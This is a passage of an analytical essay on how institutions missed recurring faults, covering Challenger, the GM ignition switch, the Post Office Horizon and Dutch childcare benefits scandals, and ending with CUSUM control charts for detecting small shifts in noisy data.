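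But anyone who also counted the nozzle joints would have found damage on ten of the 19 warm flights, and a pattern that chance would produce about 1 time in 9. The commission's conclusion that damage was almost certain below 65°F therefore depends on four flights and on knowing which joint to look at. The managers also could not have predicted from this data what would happen at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints at launch and 22 degrees below that of the coldest earlier flight. A cautious manager might have taken that gap as a reason to wait. Instead, the engineers had to show that the launch was dangerous, although their data could show only that it was unlike any earlier one.

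Thiokol's managers reversed their advice that night, over their engineers' continuing objections. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at Marshall, had been advised by his deputy to take the matter to the next level of management, but he confirmed to the Presidential Commission that he had decided not to.

### Vaughan's explanation

Diane Vaughan took up the Challenger case as a study of misconduct. She told John Davies in an interview, *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), that she had expected to find managers breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. About halfway through a year of reading the commission's hearings, she decided that she had made "a tremendous mistake". NASA's rules allowed the actions that had looked like violations. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), took another eight years. She worked mainly from documents that people had written before the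 accident and interviewed them only afterwards, because she expected hindsight to distort their memories.

Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" to explain how the engineers' judgement shifted. Engineers find something that should not have happened, study it, work out a limit beyond which it would be dangerous, and conclude that they are inside the limit. The next time it happens, it no longer surprises them. When the commission asked Mulloy what it meant to "address" a launch constraint, he said it meant checking whether the latest damage was within "our experience base". But every flight that came back damaged enlarged the experience base, so the check became easier to pass as the evidence got worse. A burnt ring in 1981 shocked the few people who knew of it, but by 1985 it took a second burnt ring to get the same reaction.

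Her other mechanism, structural secrecy, explains why people higher up did not step in. Information about the boosters went from the contractor to Marshall, then to the shuttle programme's office in Houston and finally to headquarters. People at each level had to decide what to pass on, and a problem they had judged acceptable was not obviously worth the next level's time. That is roughly how 18 pages became one. Neither Jesse Moore, who had overall responsibility for shuttle flights, nor Arnold Aldrich, who ran the programme from Houston, knew about the launch constraint or the six waivers.

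This could happen without anyone hiding anything. When the commission's chairman asked Mulloy whom he had told about the O-rings, he answered "Everyone, sir," and he may have believed it. In August 1985 he and others had briefed headquarters on every case of damage, and the commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But the briefing also concluded that it was safe to keep flying. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of the book for hospital safety staff, adds a tendency towards secrecy within silos to the explanation, but Vaughan's mechanism doesn't require it.

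Vaughan rejects the idea that managers knowingly gambled, partly because of how engineers work. No ground test could reproduce all the forces on a shuttle, so engineers expected to find faults in flight and correct them afterwards. Flying with a known flaw was normal in this work, though it looks reckless to an outsider. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she also thought one commissioner had not understood the technical language of the manager he was questioning. The engineers had accepted the risk too. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, testified that there had been a "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions.

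This is persuasive up to about the summer of 1985, but the commission's evidence fits it less well after that. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, it would be a "jump ball" whether it held, and that the result could be "loss of human life". Ebeling's October report on the team trying to fix the seals began with the word "HELP!", and in it he complained that others in the company were delaying the work. He came to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but told the commission that he had said so "not to the right people". These men no longer shared the group's belief that the joint was safe enough. To explain why their view carried so little weight, one probably has to look at who controlled money and schedules.

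Not everyone followed the rules, either. NASA's problem-reporting rules required launch constraints to be reported to Houston, but this one was not. Russell's reason for closing the problem is also hard to describe as a belief about safety.

Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. He meant that each safe landing had encouraged people to lower their standards a little, which is close to what Vaughan says. But someone playing Russian roulette knows the gun is loaded, and Vaughan makes a good case that the managers did not think they were taking a deadly risk. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol had known or should have known that the joints were hazardous. "Should have known" can be true even if Vaughan is right about what they believed. The managers'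 conduct after June 1985 looks bad by Thompson's test, which is whether mistakes of that kind were likely.

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost Columbia. Insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its way back, killing another crew of seven. Columbia Magazine reports that the accident board's findings echoed those on Challenger. The board had sought Vaughan's help, so its agreement with her is not independent support for her theory. Even so, the similar findings suggest that a famous inquiry may not prevent a repetition. At a NASA lunch after the board reported, a woman in tears told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again." Staff could not have learned from the history alone which of the thousands of issues on NASA's critical list to reopen.

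### A switch that turned too easily

A car's ignition switch has to stay in the "run" position while the car is moving. In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models, the spring-loaded plunger that held it there was too weak. A heavy key ring, a rough road or a knock from the driver could turn the key to "accessory". The engine then stalled and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. NHTSA's *Special Order* (2014), in which the US road safety regulator demanded information, describes how the airbags might also fail to inflate if the key moved at the wrong moment in a crash.

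GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His law firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. The firm was also one of GM's outside law firms, which is a reason for some caution about where he put the blame.

The ignition switch took much less force to turn than General Motors specified. A chart that General Motors (2014) gave to Congress shows a required turning force of 20 newton-centimetres, plus or minus 5. McSwain Engineering (2014) measured a switch from a 2005 Cobalt at 9.24, about 62% of the minimum of 15. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told senators that a single engineer had approved the part. That engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, had specialised in switches. Thomas (2014), in *GM Found Ignition Switch Issues In 2001 With Saturn*, reports that the fault had already appeared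 in 2001 on a pre-production Saturn Ion, and that a GM report gave the cause as "low detent plunger force".

GM's engineers noticed the stalls as soon as the Cobalt went on sale. They opened an engineering inquiry in 2004, considered several fixes and adopted none. GM cited "the lead time required, cost and effectiveness", according to Just Auto. On 28 February 2005 GM told its dealers, but not its customers, that drivers could turn the engine off by accident, and suggested that owners take unnecessary items off their key chains.

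The next day engineers presented possible solutions to the VAPIR, one of two committees that reviewed changes to cars already in production. It included specialists in different vehicle systems to spot when a fault in one part might affect another. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) states that the presentation listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch. GM later approved a redesign of the switch and then cancelled it. In June 2005 it opened and closed another investigation within five days, and in November it issued a service bulletin that offered an insert for the key.

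The engineers treated the stalls as a matter of customer convenience, and Valukas traces most of what followed to this classification. If the switch was a nuisance, it was sensible to ask whether each fix was worth its cost, and successive committees did. The engineers who looked at the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to accessory also disabled the airbags. Somebody at GM must have known this, because the company had designed the car that way.

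The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, objected that stalling alone should have been enough to treat the switch as a safety problem. In a letter to Valukas, it accused him of leaving out documents showing that GM's senior managers had considered stalling a safety defect, and death reports that pointed to the switch as early as 2004. If the group is right, a missing technical fact does not fully explain the failure, because GM's engineers or their managers also held the Cobalt to a looser standard than the company applied elsewhere.

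NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as writing that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not identify a decision-maker. This is close to the problem of many hands, except that one of the people involved was easy to identify.

### Why the engineers could not explain their data

On 26 April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a switch with a new plunger and spring that made the key harder to turn. He did not give it a new part number. The supplier, Delphi, began delivering the better switch, and GM's records continued to show one part for every model year. In a chronology for Congress, General Motors (2014) still listed the date the new switch reached production as unknown.

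In 2007 John Sprague, an engineer who worked with GM's lawyers on liability cases, began to track Cobalts whose airbags had not inflated. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes how he noticed a pattern and correctly suspected the ignition. He also saw that the failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether GM had changed the switch, which it had.

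But a design change normally brings a new part number, and there was none. When colleagues asked DeGiorgio in 2009, he said that the switch had not changed. Sprague's observation that the failures had stopped in newer cars therefore counted against his own theory, because if the same switch was causing them, they should have continued. The reasoning was sound, but the switch had in fact changed. The engineers had missed this despite checking in the two most obvious ways, by looking at the part number and asking the man responsible.

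Measuring switches from scrapped cars could easily have added to the confusion, because mechanics had replaced the switches in some older cars, sometimes after the improved part came in. GM did not know how many owners had paid for replacements outside the warranty. An engineer who removed a switch from a 2005 car might have measured a newer one without knowing it. Road tests were little help either. According to Insurance Journal (2014), a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

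Two outside investigations of a fatal Cobalt crash had already linked the ignition switch to the airbags' failure, one by a Wisconsin state trooper named Young in 2007 and the other by a team from Indiana University. Both had to explain everything about one wrecked car, while GM had split the same facts between people who dealt with stalls and people who dealt with airbags. GM had the trooper's report in its files in 2007, but no engineer who investigated the switches reported seeing it until 2014.

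Two sets of investigators with less information than GM worked out the link. This is strong evidence for Turner's view of what happens during an incubation period, and against Perrow's theory, which would imply that the problem was too complex to understand. But the successful outsiders are a selected group, because nobody has collected the mistaken theories that other police officers and lawyers had about Cobalt crashes. GM could not have followed up every one.

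The regulator, NHTSA, did not pursue the link either, although it was outside the company and had paid for the Indiana team's investigation, according to congressional staff findings in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014). The staff thought NHTSA had enough information to identify a possible defect by 2007.

By 2011 GM's staff knew that Cobalt airbags were failing in a pattern and that the switch might be the cause, and the company's outside lawyers had warned of punitive damages. GM assigned an investigator that August, and more than two years of studies followed. A much simpler comparison settled the matter in 2013, when an expert working for a lawyer suing GM took apart an old switch and a new one. According to McSwain Engineering's slides, a new replacement switch took 17.57 newton-centimetres to turn, almost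 twice as much as the 2005 one. On 29 October 2013 Delphi confirmed that the switch had been changed. GM began the recall in February 2014, ten months after its staff had learned of the expert's finding.

The detection lag was about seven years if measured from the first Cobalt stalls in 2004 to 2011, when staff suspected the switch, or about 13 years if measured from the Ion report of 2001 to the recall. For the last three of those 13 years, people who could have pressed for action had been told what was probably wrong, so that period was not really a blind spot. Valukas found no sense of urgency among these people.

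How much anyone concealed is less clear. Valukas wrote that DeGiorgio's decision to keep the part number was deliberate and had misled investigators for years. DeGiorgio testified that he did not remember authorising the change (Fortune, 2014). The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* summarised the company-wide findings as ignorance and bureaucratic delay, not a deliberate cover-up. But *General Motors*, a business-school case by Wanasika and Conner (2018), cites a criminal settlement of September 2015 under which GM was to forfeit $900 million and admit to concealing information from the regulator. Both accounts can be true if they refer to different years.

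In *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, Clarence Ditlow, the head of the Center for Auto Safety, said that the longer plunger GM adopted in 2006 had existed since 2001, and that Valukas never established who had put the short one into production instead. This gap is surprising given all the documents and interviews Valukas had.

### Counting the dead

GM linked the switch to at least 13 deaths. A compensation fund run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted more than 100, according to Wanasika and Conner. *Anton valukas gm report earnings* gives 124, but it is a garbled web copy of an encyclopaedia article and a poor source for an exact figure. By either count, the fund accepted roughly ten times as many deaths as GM had linked to the switch.

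GM and the fund were counting different things. GM counted crashes in which it could link an airbag's failure to the switch. An earlier version of its count, in ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, was at least 12 deaths in 54 crashes. General Motors (2014) told Congress that it had searched its own legal database and the regulator's file of complaints, and it labelled a crash "inconclusive" when it could get no more information to rule the switch in or out. GM also left out a victim in a back seat, where a front airbag could not have helped. The fund decided claims that families brought, with whatever evidence they had. A driver who loses power steering at speed may die because of the switch, whether or not the airbag would have saved them.

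Thomas's headline mentions a study with a much higher figure of 303 deaths in crashes where airbags did not inflate. That total would include crashes in which the airbags were never meant to inflate, so it is better read as an upper limit. GM's figure is closer to a minimum, and the true number is probably nearer the fund's.

### Who knew, and how often it came to nothing

Both inquiries are strongest where a dated document contradicts someone's later recollection. Mulloy said that everyone knew about the O-rings, but the papers for Challenger's readiness review do not mention them. DeGiorgio did not remember changing the switch, but Delphi had a record of the change. An inquiry with enough access can establish who received a document and on what day. It is harder to establish who understood the information, as with the trooper's report, which was in GM's files for seven years, and the August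 1985 briefing, where NASA headquarters heard nearly everything about the O-rings.

Neither inquiry reported how often similar signs were followed by no harm. The commission could test the effect of cold because it had records of flights both with and without damage, but it had no comparable record of NASA's decisions. Michael Weeks, the headquarters official who signed the 1983 waiver, recalled that people had thought the boosters "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Other parts of the shuttle evidently worried them more, but did not cause the loss of Challenger. To find out how dangerous it is to accept an anomaly and keep flying, somebody would have to count the problems in Marshall's tracking system that engineers accepted in the same way and that caused no further trouble. At GM, the equivalent would be to count how many of the faults that the two committees treated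 as mere inconveniences in 2005 later hurt anyone.

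## Public inquiries into automated systems: Post Office Horizon and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The fault at the British Post Office was harder to see than a burnt O-ring at NASA or an easily turned key at GM, because it lay in Horizon, the accounting system that the company used to judge whether its branches were honest. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 people who ran local branches on evidence from Horizon. The charges were theft, fraud and false accounting. There had been only 90 such convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after a pilot of Horizon began in 1996, so the average rose from about eight a year to more than 50.

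The people convicted were subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, often alongside a shop. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, operated Horizon for the Post Office from its national launch in 2000. An online version replaced the original in 2010. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024. Many more subpostmasters lost money without going to court. Compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

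In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled on the reliability of the Horizon software in a case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has so far published only the first volume of its report, in July 2025, which covers the harm to victims and their compensation. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote on 8 July that the other five volumes would appear together and were still "some months away". Those volumes will cover who did what, so for now the 2019 judgment is the best official account of how the fault stayed hidden.

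### How a software fault became a shortfall

Every four or five weeks a subpostmaster had to balance the branch's books. Horizon started with the cash and stock at the beginning of the period, added and subtracted every transaction, and calculated how much the branch should now have. The subpostmaster then counted what was there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. Theft or a clerk giving the wrong change could cause this. But a shortfall would also appear if no cash was missing and Horizon's figure was too high, and recounting the money could not show which had happened.

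*Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) describes one such fault. In some remote places, a subpostmaster from a nearby branch runs a post office for only a few hours a week, in a van or a village hall. Cash travels between the two sites in barcoded pouches, and the subpostmaster records each transfer on Horizon. In October 2015 the subpostmaster at Dalmellington transferred £8,000, but Horizon recorded £32,000.

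The cause was a conflict between two small programs, one that ran when a user logged on and one that ran when Horizon forced a user to log out. The second did not shut the first down properly, which left an unfinished task in the system's queue. When the user logged back in and recorded a pouch, Horizon checked the queue, found it was not empty and repeated the last step. The delivery screen stayed open with the Enter key still active, and each further press recorded the same pouch again. The subpostmaster pressed it three more times, as is natural when a screen seems stuck, and the books then showed £24,000 that had never existed.

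In the accounts, the bug looked identical to a person recording a delivery four times by mistake. The Post Office's barrister made this point at the trial, and Fraser replied that it helped the other side, because it meant the bug left no visible sign.

Fujitsu then searched its files for duplicate pouches and found 112 possible cases going back to February 2010, 65 of them in the first year. Software changes in April 2010 and January 2011 may have fixed most of the problem, but neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office recognised what remained as a bug until late 2015. In 108 of the cases, the Post Office or the subpostmaster had corrected the books at the time. On the evidence before the court, no subpostmaster ended up paying for this fault.

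The corrections count somewhat in favour of how the Post Office treated subpostmasters, but they also help to explain the delay. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, said that the Post Office corrected errors in cash deliveries about 20,000 times a year. The Dalmellington cases would have been roughly one in a thousand of these corrections. A clerk who dealt with one had good reason to assume that somebody had pressed a key too many times, and once the clerk had corrected the books, no discrepancy remained to investigate.

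Another bug shows the consequences more clearly. Horizon had failed to delete some temporary records, and a year later it added them to the accounts of 14 branches. One branch appeared to have lost £9,799.88. In 2011–12 the two branches with the largest discrepancies reported them, and the Post Office wrote off the amounts without asking Fujitsu to look for a cause. The error recurred at the same point the following year. This time a report reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, and its engineers had found the cause by 28 February.

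The problem had gone unexplained for a year, but somebody with access to the right records explained it in three days. As with the ignition switch, this favours Turner's theory over Perrow's, though only weakly, because this bug was a simple one in a single calculation and others took far longer to explain.

### How the pattern came apart

Each subpostmaster could see only their own branch. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, notes that any claimant had personal experience of only a small part of Horizon, and that a view of the whole had to come from Fujitsu's staff and the expert witnesses. The obvious way to find out whether others had the same trouble was to ring the helpline, but many subpostmasters have said that the staff told them nobody else did. Even if some call handlers believed this, it did harm, because a person who thinks that 12,000 other branches balance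 will tend to look for the mistake in their own, and may pay the shortfall to end the matter.

The Post Office then treated the shortfall as the individual subpostmaster's responsibility. It could recover the money as a debt or treat the case as theft or false accounting, and it brought many of the prosecutions itself. Its debt collectors and investigators kept a separate file on each person, and they could close a file without asking how many others were like it.

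Fujitsu had records that could have linked the cases. Its support staff kept a ticket, called a PEAK, for each reported incident, and a log of known errors. One bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could cause errors in transfers of cash between tills within a branch, and had probably been in the system since 2000. In February 2006 Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu support specialist, wrote that the underlying problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". As far as Fraser could tell, nobody told the subpostmasters.

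In several tickets, Fujitsu's staff blamed the user even though a visiting engineer or one of the Post Office's own auditors had watched the problem happen and ruled out user error. In others, the text said that the user was not to blame, but staff closed the ticket under a code for user error. Anyone who later used those codes to measure Horizon's reliability would have counted software faults as human errors. The unchanged part number had misled GM's engineers in much the same way.

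By the end of the trial the court had a list of 29 suspected bugs and defects. Fraser (2019), in *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, accepts nearly all of them as real in some form, though several did not affect branch accounts and one came from faulty communications outside Horizon. The two experts agreed that there was strong evidence that at least 12 of the 29 had caused lasting discrepancies.

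The Post Office could also have examined some totals without help from Fujitsu. Branches sold National Lottery tickets on a separate terminal, and those sales did not pass automatically into Horizon. In 2007 the Post Office issued corrections worth about £22.8 million for lottery accounts. In 2012, when it introduced an automatic feed, the figure fell below £1 million. Fraser took this as a sign that the split between the two systems had caused the errors, rather than carelessness in the branches. He is probably right about the cause, but the new feed cannot explain the whole drop, because the yearly total had already halved by 2010.

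The Post Office's lawyers also had doubts. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised the Post Office on its prosecutions, warned in writing that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for the prosecution had known about bugs and had not told the courts. Legal advice is confidential for good reasons, but in this case confidentiality kept the warning from the convicted subpostmasters' lawyers until 2020.

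### Unknown, unshared and withheld

Only some of this was a blind spot. The Dalmellington bug was one until late 2015, since no one at either company had recognised it. The bug that came back after a year was a blind spot in a weaker sense, because the Post Office knew about two odd losses but did not find out that they had a common cause. With Callendar Square, people at Fujitsu understood that there was a recurring fault, but they shared that knowledge only as far as it suited them. Fraser found tickets in which staff debated whether to tell the Post Office or the subpostmasters about a problem.

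Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely, which matters a great deal if the prosecution argues that only the subpostmaster could have changed them. Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried to hide the extent of this access from the court until shortly before the trial, and might not have told the Post Office everything either. The Post Office had therefore made misleading public statements, possibly in good faith.

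It is difficult to argue that the Post Office had no reason to investigate Horizon after 2009. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026) dates the first public warnings to May of that year, when the magazine reported subpostmasters' complaints about the system. In September 2010 a Fujitsu engineer wrote a report on a bug that affected about 60 branches, hiding discrepancies from the user while leaving them in the central accounts. The Post Office later brought in independent investigators, Second Sight, and set up a mediation scheme, but it dismissed the investigators and closed the scheme in 2015. It formally admitted three bugs to the claimants in July 2016 but fought the case for another three years.

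Even then, the Post Office answered evidence with assertion. Mr Latif, whom it had trusted to train other subpostmasters, told the court that he had moved £2,000 between terminals in his branch and that the money had vanished from the system. The Post Office replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the right steps. Fraser called the attitude "institutional obstinacy" and compared it to maintaining that the earth is flat.

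It is still unclear how much the Post Office's senior managers knew and how much they declined to find out. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* first reports that managers at both companies were aware of the flaws. In the findings it then quotes from the first volume, Fujitsu employees knew of the bugs, but Post Office officials only "should have known". The finding about the officials describes Thompson's negligent ignorance, which is a different charge from lying. The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* notes that Williams left the question of fault to later volumes. According to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, the police have 53 people of interest and had interviewed 13 of them under caution by May 2026. They aim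 to send files to prosecutors in early 2028, but say this could slip by up to five years without more money.

The same uncertainty applies to individual cases. Fraser decided what Horizon could do to a branch's accounts and left later trials to settle which claimants' losses it had caused. Parliament then quashed the convictions as a group. Nobody has established how many of the 900 or so shortfalls came from bugs, how many from honest mistakes and how many from theft, and for most it is probably too late to find out. The judgment does show that the evidence could not support the convictions.

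### The presumption that the computer was right

English law made it harder still to find the fault. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal trial to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended dropping the requirement, and the change took effect in 2000, just as Horizon was reaching the branches. As Computer Weekly explains, courts now presume that a computer operated correctly unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary.

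There is a reasonable case for some such rule. Courts often see computer records, such as phone bills and bank statements, and requiring prosecutors to call a software expert for each one would waste a great deal of effort. A defendant who has evidence of a fault can also rebut the presumption.

A subpostmaster who said that the money had never been missing had to produce evidence that the computer was faulty. The best evidence was in Fujitsu's tickets and error logs, which subpostmasters could request only if they knew the records existed. A defendant in a small criminal case had far less chance of getting them than the claimants in the group litigation, who had trouble even with experienced lawyers and a specialist. Fraser notes that Fujitsu, through the Post Office, had earlier played down the records' relevance, and that it handed over another 5,000 entries from its log of known errors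 in September 2019, months after the trial had ended.

The presumption that Horizon was working also limited what the Post Office could learn from its own trials. If prosecutors had had to prove this in each case, someone would have had to examine the records every time and would probably have found the bugs within a few years. Because no such check was required, each conviction could seem to confirm that Horizon was sound, even though the court had only assumed it.

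Horizon's defenders relied on its general reliability, which is a weak guide to any one disputed shortfall. The Post Office's barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a bug. Suppose bugs were about that rare and spoiled only one balance in 10,000. With 12,000 branches each balancing 12 times a year, there would still be about 14 false shortfalls annually. If theft were equally rare, half of the shortfalls from these two causes would come from bugs, and an investigator who assumed theft would be wrong half the time. To judge a shortfall, an investigator needs to know how common bugs are compared with thefts, which the overall number of correct transactions does not show.

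The two expert witnesses differed in this way. Worden started from the reliability of the whole system, and in Fraser's view his evidence showed little more than that Horizon worked well most of the time. Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, worked from the tickets. Because he was looking for bugs, his collection of incidents could not measure how often they occurred, and he agreed that the current system was relatively robust. But his method was the right one for deciding whether a particular person's account could be true.

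Reform has been slow. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked for views on the presumption. In September 2026 the government's website still listed it as a closed call for evidence, which suggests that the government had not published a decision. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues for urgent change. It cites reports that a bug in the courts' own software had made evidence disappear, or appear to, and that staff had covered it up.

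### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch case, the rules and the computer system largely did what their makers intended, which suggests that better software alone would not prevent scandals like the one at the Post Office.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. For years, if a family could not prove that it had paid its full share, or had some other gap in its paperwork, officials reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. For example, a family might have childcare costs of €12,000 and a benefit of €10,000, but be able to document only €11,500 of payments. Under this all-or-nothing reading, it owed the full €10,000, although a proportionate correction would have been about €420.

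Political pressure made the problem worse. In 2013 the Dutch public learned that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded tougher action. A team at the tax authority began pursuing childcare agencies it suspected of fraud and stopped payments to their customers as a group. The authority also used a model that scored applications by risk so that officials could check the riskiest first. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, though it resulted from people's decisions rather than a malfunction.

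This kind of selection can also produce evidence that seems to justify it. If 4 per cent of all families made a mistake in their paperwork, whatever their nationality, and officials checked 10 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the others, they would find four mistakes per thousand Dutch families and 16 per thousand other families. Anyone who read those totals without knowing how many families officials had checked would conclude that foreigners were four times as careless, and might check them more.

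A committee of the Dutch parliament reported on the affair in December 2020, in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Besides the tax authority, it blamed ministers for pressing for results against fraud, parliament for passing a severe law, and the administrative courts for upholding the severe reading of it. The government resigned in January 2021. A second committee examined the treatment of suspected fraud in general and published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in February 2024. It found failures in all three branches of the state and warned that the same thing could happen again.

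More was already known in the Dutch case. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in an internal memo that officials had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. The authority did not act on her advice. That August the National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same group. Each judgment against a parent also set out the facts of that case. But no one in these institutions was required to look at the cases together and ask whether parliament had meant this to happen to so many families. This was an example of the problem of many hands, with responsibility spread across an unusually large number of people. Officials could say that they were applying the law, judges that parliament had written it, and members of parliament that they had not seen the files.

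The courts' role is the most instructive because they were supposed to act as a check. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, abandoned the all-or-nothing interpretation and held that officials could reclaim a proportionate amount. Parliament had not changed the rule, so the judges could have ruled this way years earlier, but they had treated one interpretation of the law as the law itself.

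### When the record is the standard

In both cases, the institution treated a discrepancy as evidence only about the person involved. The Post Office took a shortfall to mean that the subpostmaster had lost or stolen money, and the Dutch tax authority took a missing receipt to mean that the parent had no right to the benefit. More discrepancies therefore led only to more suspects. If officials had also treated each one as a small piece of evidence about the system, a few dozen might have been enough to start an investigation.

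Even a sceptical investigator at the Post Office or a sympathetic official at the tax authority would have had to follow rules on how to interpret a discrepancy. This differs from the ordinary tendency to trust a machine too much, which experiments can measure in individuals. Accused subpostmasters also had to supply proof from logs held by the supplier, and accused parents from paperwork that was sometimes years old. Both institutions had less reason to look for errors that cost other people money than for errors that cost the institutions money.

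The remedies are different, however. If Fujitsu had fixed every bug in Horizon, most of the false shortfalls behind the prosecutions would never have appeared. At the Dutch tax authority, a computer system without errors would have applied the all-or-nothing rule to even more families.

Two scandals cannot show how often checking people against automated records leads to harm, since banks, tax offices and benefit agencies do it every day. The share of disputes in which an institution finds its own system at fault would be more useful. However, a share near zero could mean either that the system is excellent or that nobody is really checking, and Fujitsu's closure codes would have given a reassuringly low number for the second reason. To tell which explanation is right, an independent investigator would have to re-examine a random sample of the disputes the institution had won, using the original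 records.

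## Statistical reconstructions: when could the problem have been seen?

Inquiries work mostly from what people wrote down and what they say they remember. Without relying on either, a statistician can ask the narrower question of when a standard test would have raised the alarm if someone had run it on the figures as they came in. Running a detection method on past records in this way is called a back-test. Some of the best-known back-tests concern British doctors and hospitals, because officials register every death whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

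### A small change in noisy figures

Suppose a company gets 50 complaints in an average week, and the number varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5. About one ordinary week in 12 will bring 57 or more. A manager who investigated every such week would usually find nothing and would soon stop looking.

The usual safeguard is a control chart, devised by the American engineer Walter Shewhart. Its upper limit, here 65 complaints, is three standard deviations above the average, and the manager investigates only the weeks that exceed it. *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons*, an article in The Lancet, explains that the chart separates common causes of variation from special causes so that people can respond correctly to each.

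If a fault adds five complaints every week, most weeks will still be well below 65. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a Shewhart chart takes 44 observations on average to catch a rise of one standard deviation, or about ten months here. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, points out that such a chart uses only the current observation. It therefore can't take into account that ten slightly high weeks in a row are much stronger evidence than one.

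The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps that history as a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h

Here x(t) is the number of complaints in week t, and S(t−1) is the total carried over from the week before, starting at zero. The reference value k is usually halfway between the normal level and the lowest raised level worth detecting, so to detect a rise from 50 to 55 the manager would set k at 52.5. Normally x is below k on average and the total tends to fall. The total can't go below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't offset a later rise in complaints. The threshold h is the total at which the manager investigates, here 25.

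| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, x | 48 | 54 | 50 | 47 | 57 | 55 | 61 | 53 | 58 | 57 |
| Running total, S | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 7 | 15.5 | 16 | 21.5 | 26 |

In this invented series, the fault begins in week 5. No single week reaches 65, but the running total passes 25 in week 10. The running total was last at zero in week 4, which gives the manager a reasonable estimate of when the trouble started.

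A lower threshold would have caught the fault sooner, but it would also have raised more false alarms. The thresholds below come from a table in Bourazas's lectures, converted to complaints, and the delays are calculated with an approximate formula he gives.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in catching a rise of 5 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 50 weeks | 5 weeks |
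| 17.5 | 200 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 22 | 500 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 25 | 1,000 weeks | 10 weeks |

This trade-off is worthwhile for a single chart, since doubling the delay makes false alarms twenty times rarer. But a company running 1,000 charts at the highest threshold would still get about one false alarm a week.

The figures also assume that one week's complaints don't help predict the next week's. But complaints and illnesses often come in runs, and Bourazas shows that a moderate correlation between successive observations can cut the time between false alarms from 200 periods to 38. CUSUM charts are slightly slower than Shewhart charts to catch a large, sudden jump, so people often use both.

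### When a fault affects few cases

A CUSUM chart of the overall failure rate is much less useful when a fault is severe but affects few cases. A routing fault at the AI company Anthropic initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests. If a fault affected the same share of cases and raised their failure rate from 5 to 50 per cent, the overall rate would rise only to 5.36 per cent, because the other cases would still fail 5 per cent of the time.

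To find out whether such a change is real, an analyst might compare cases from before and after it. The usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

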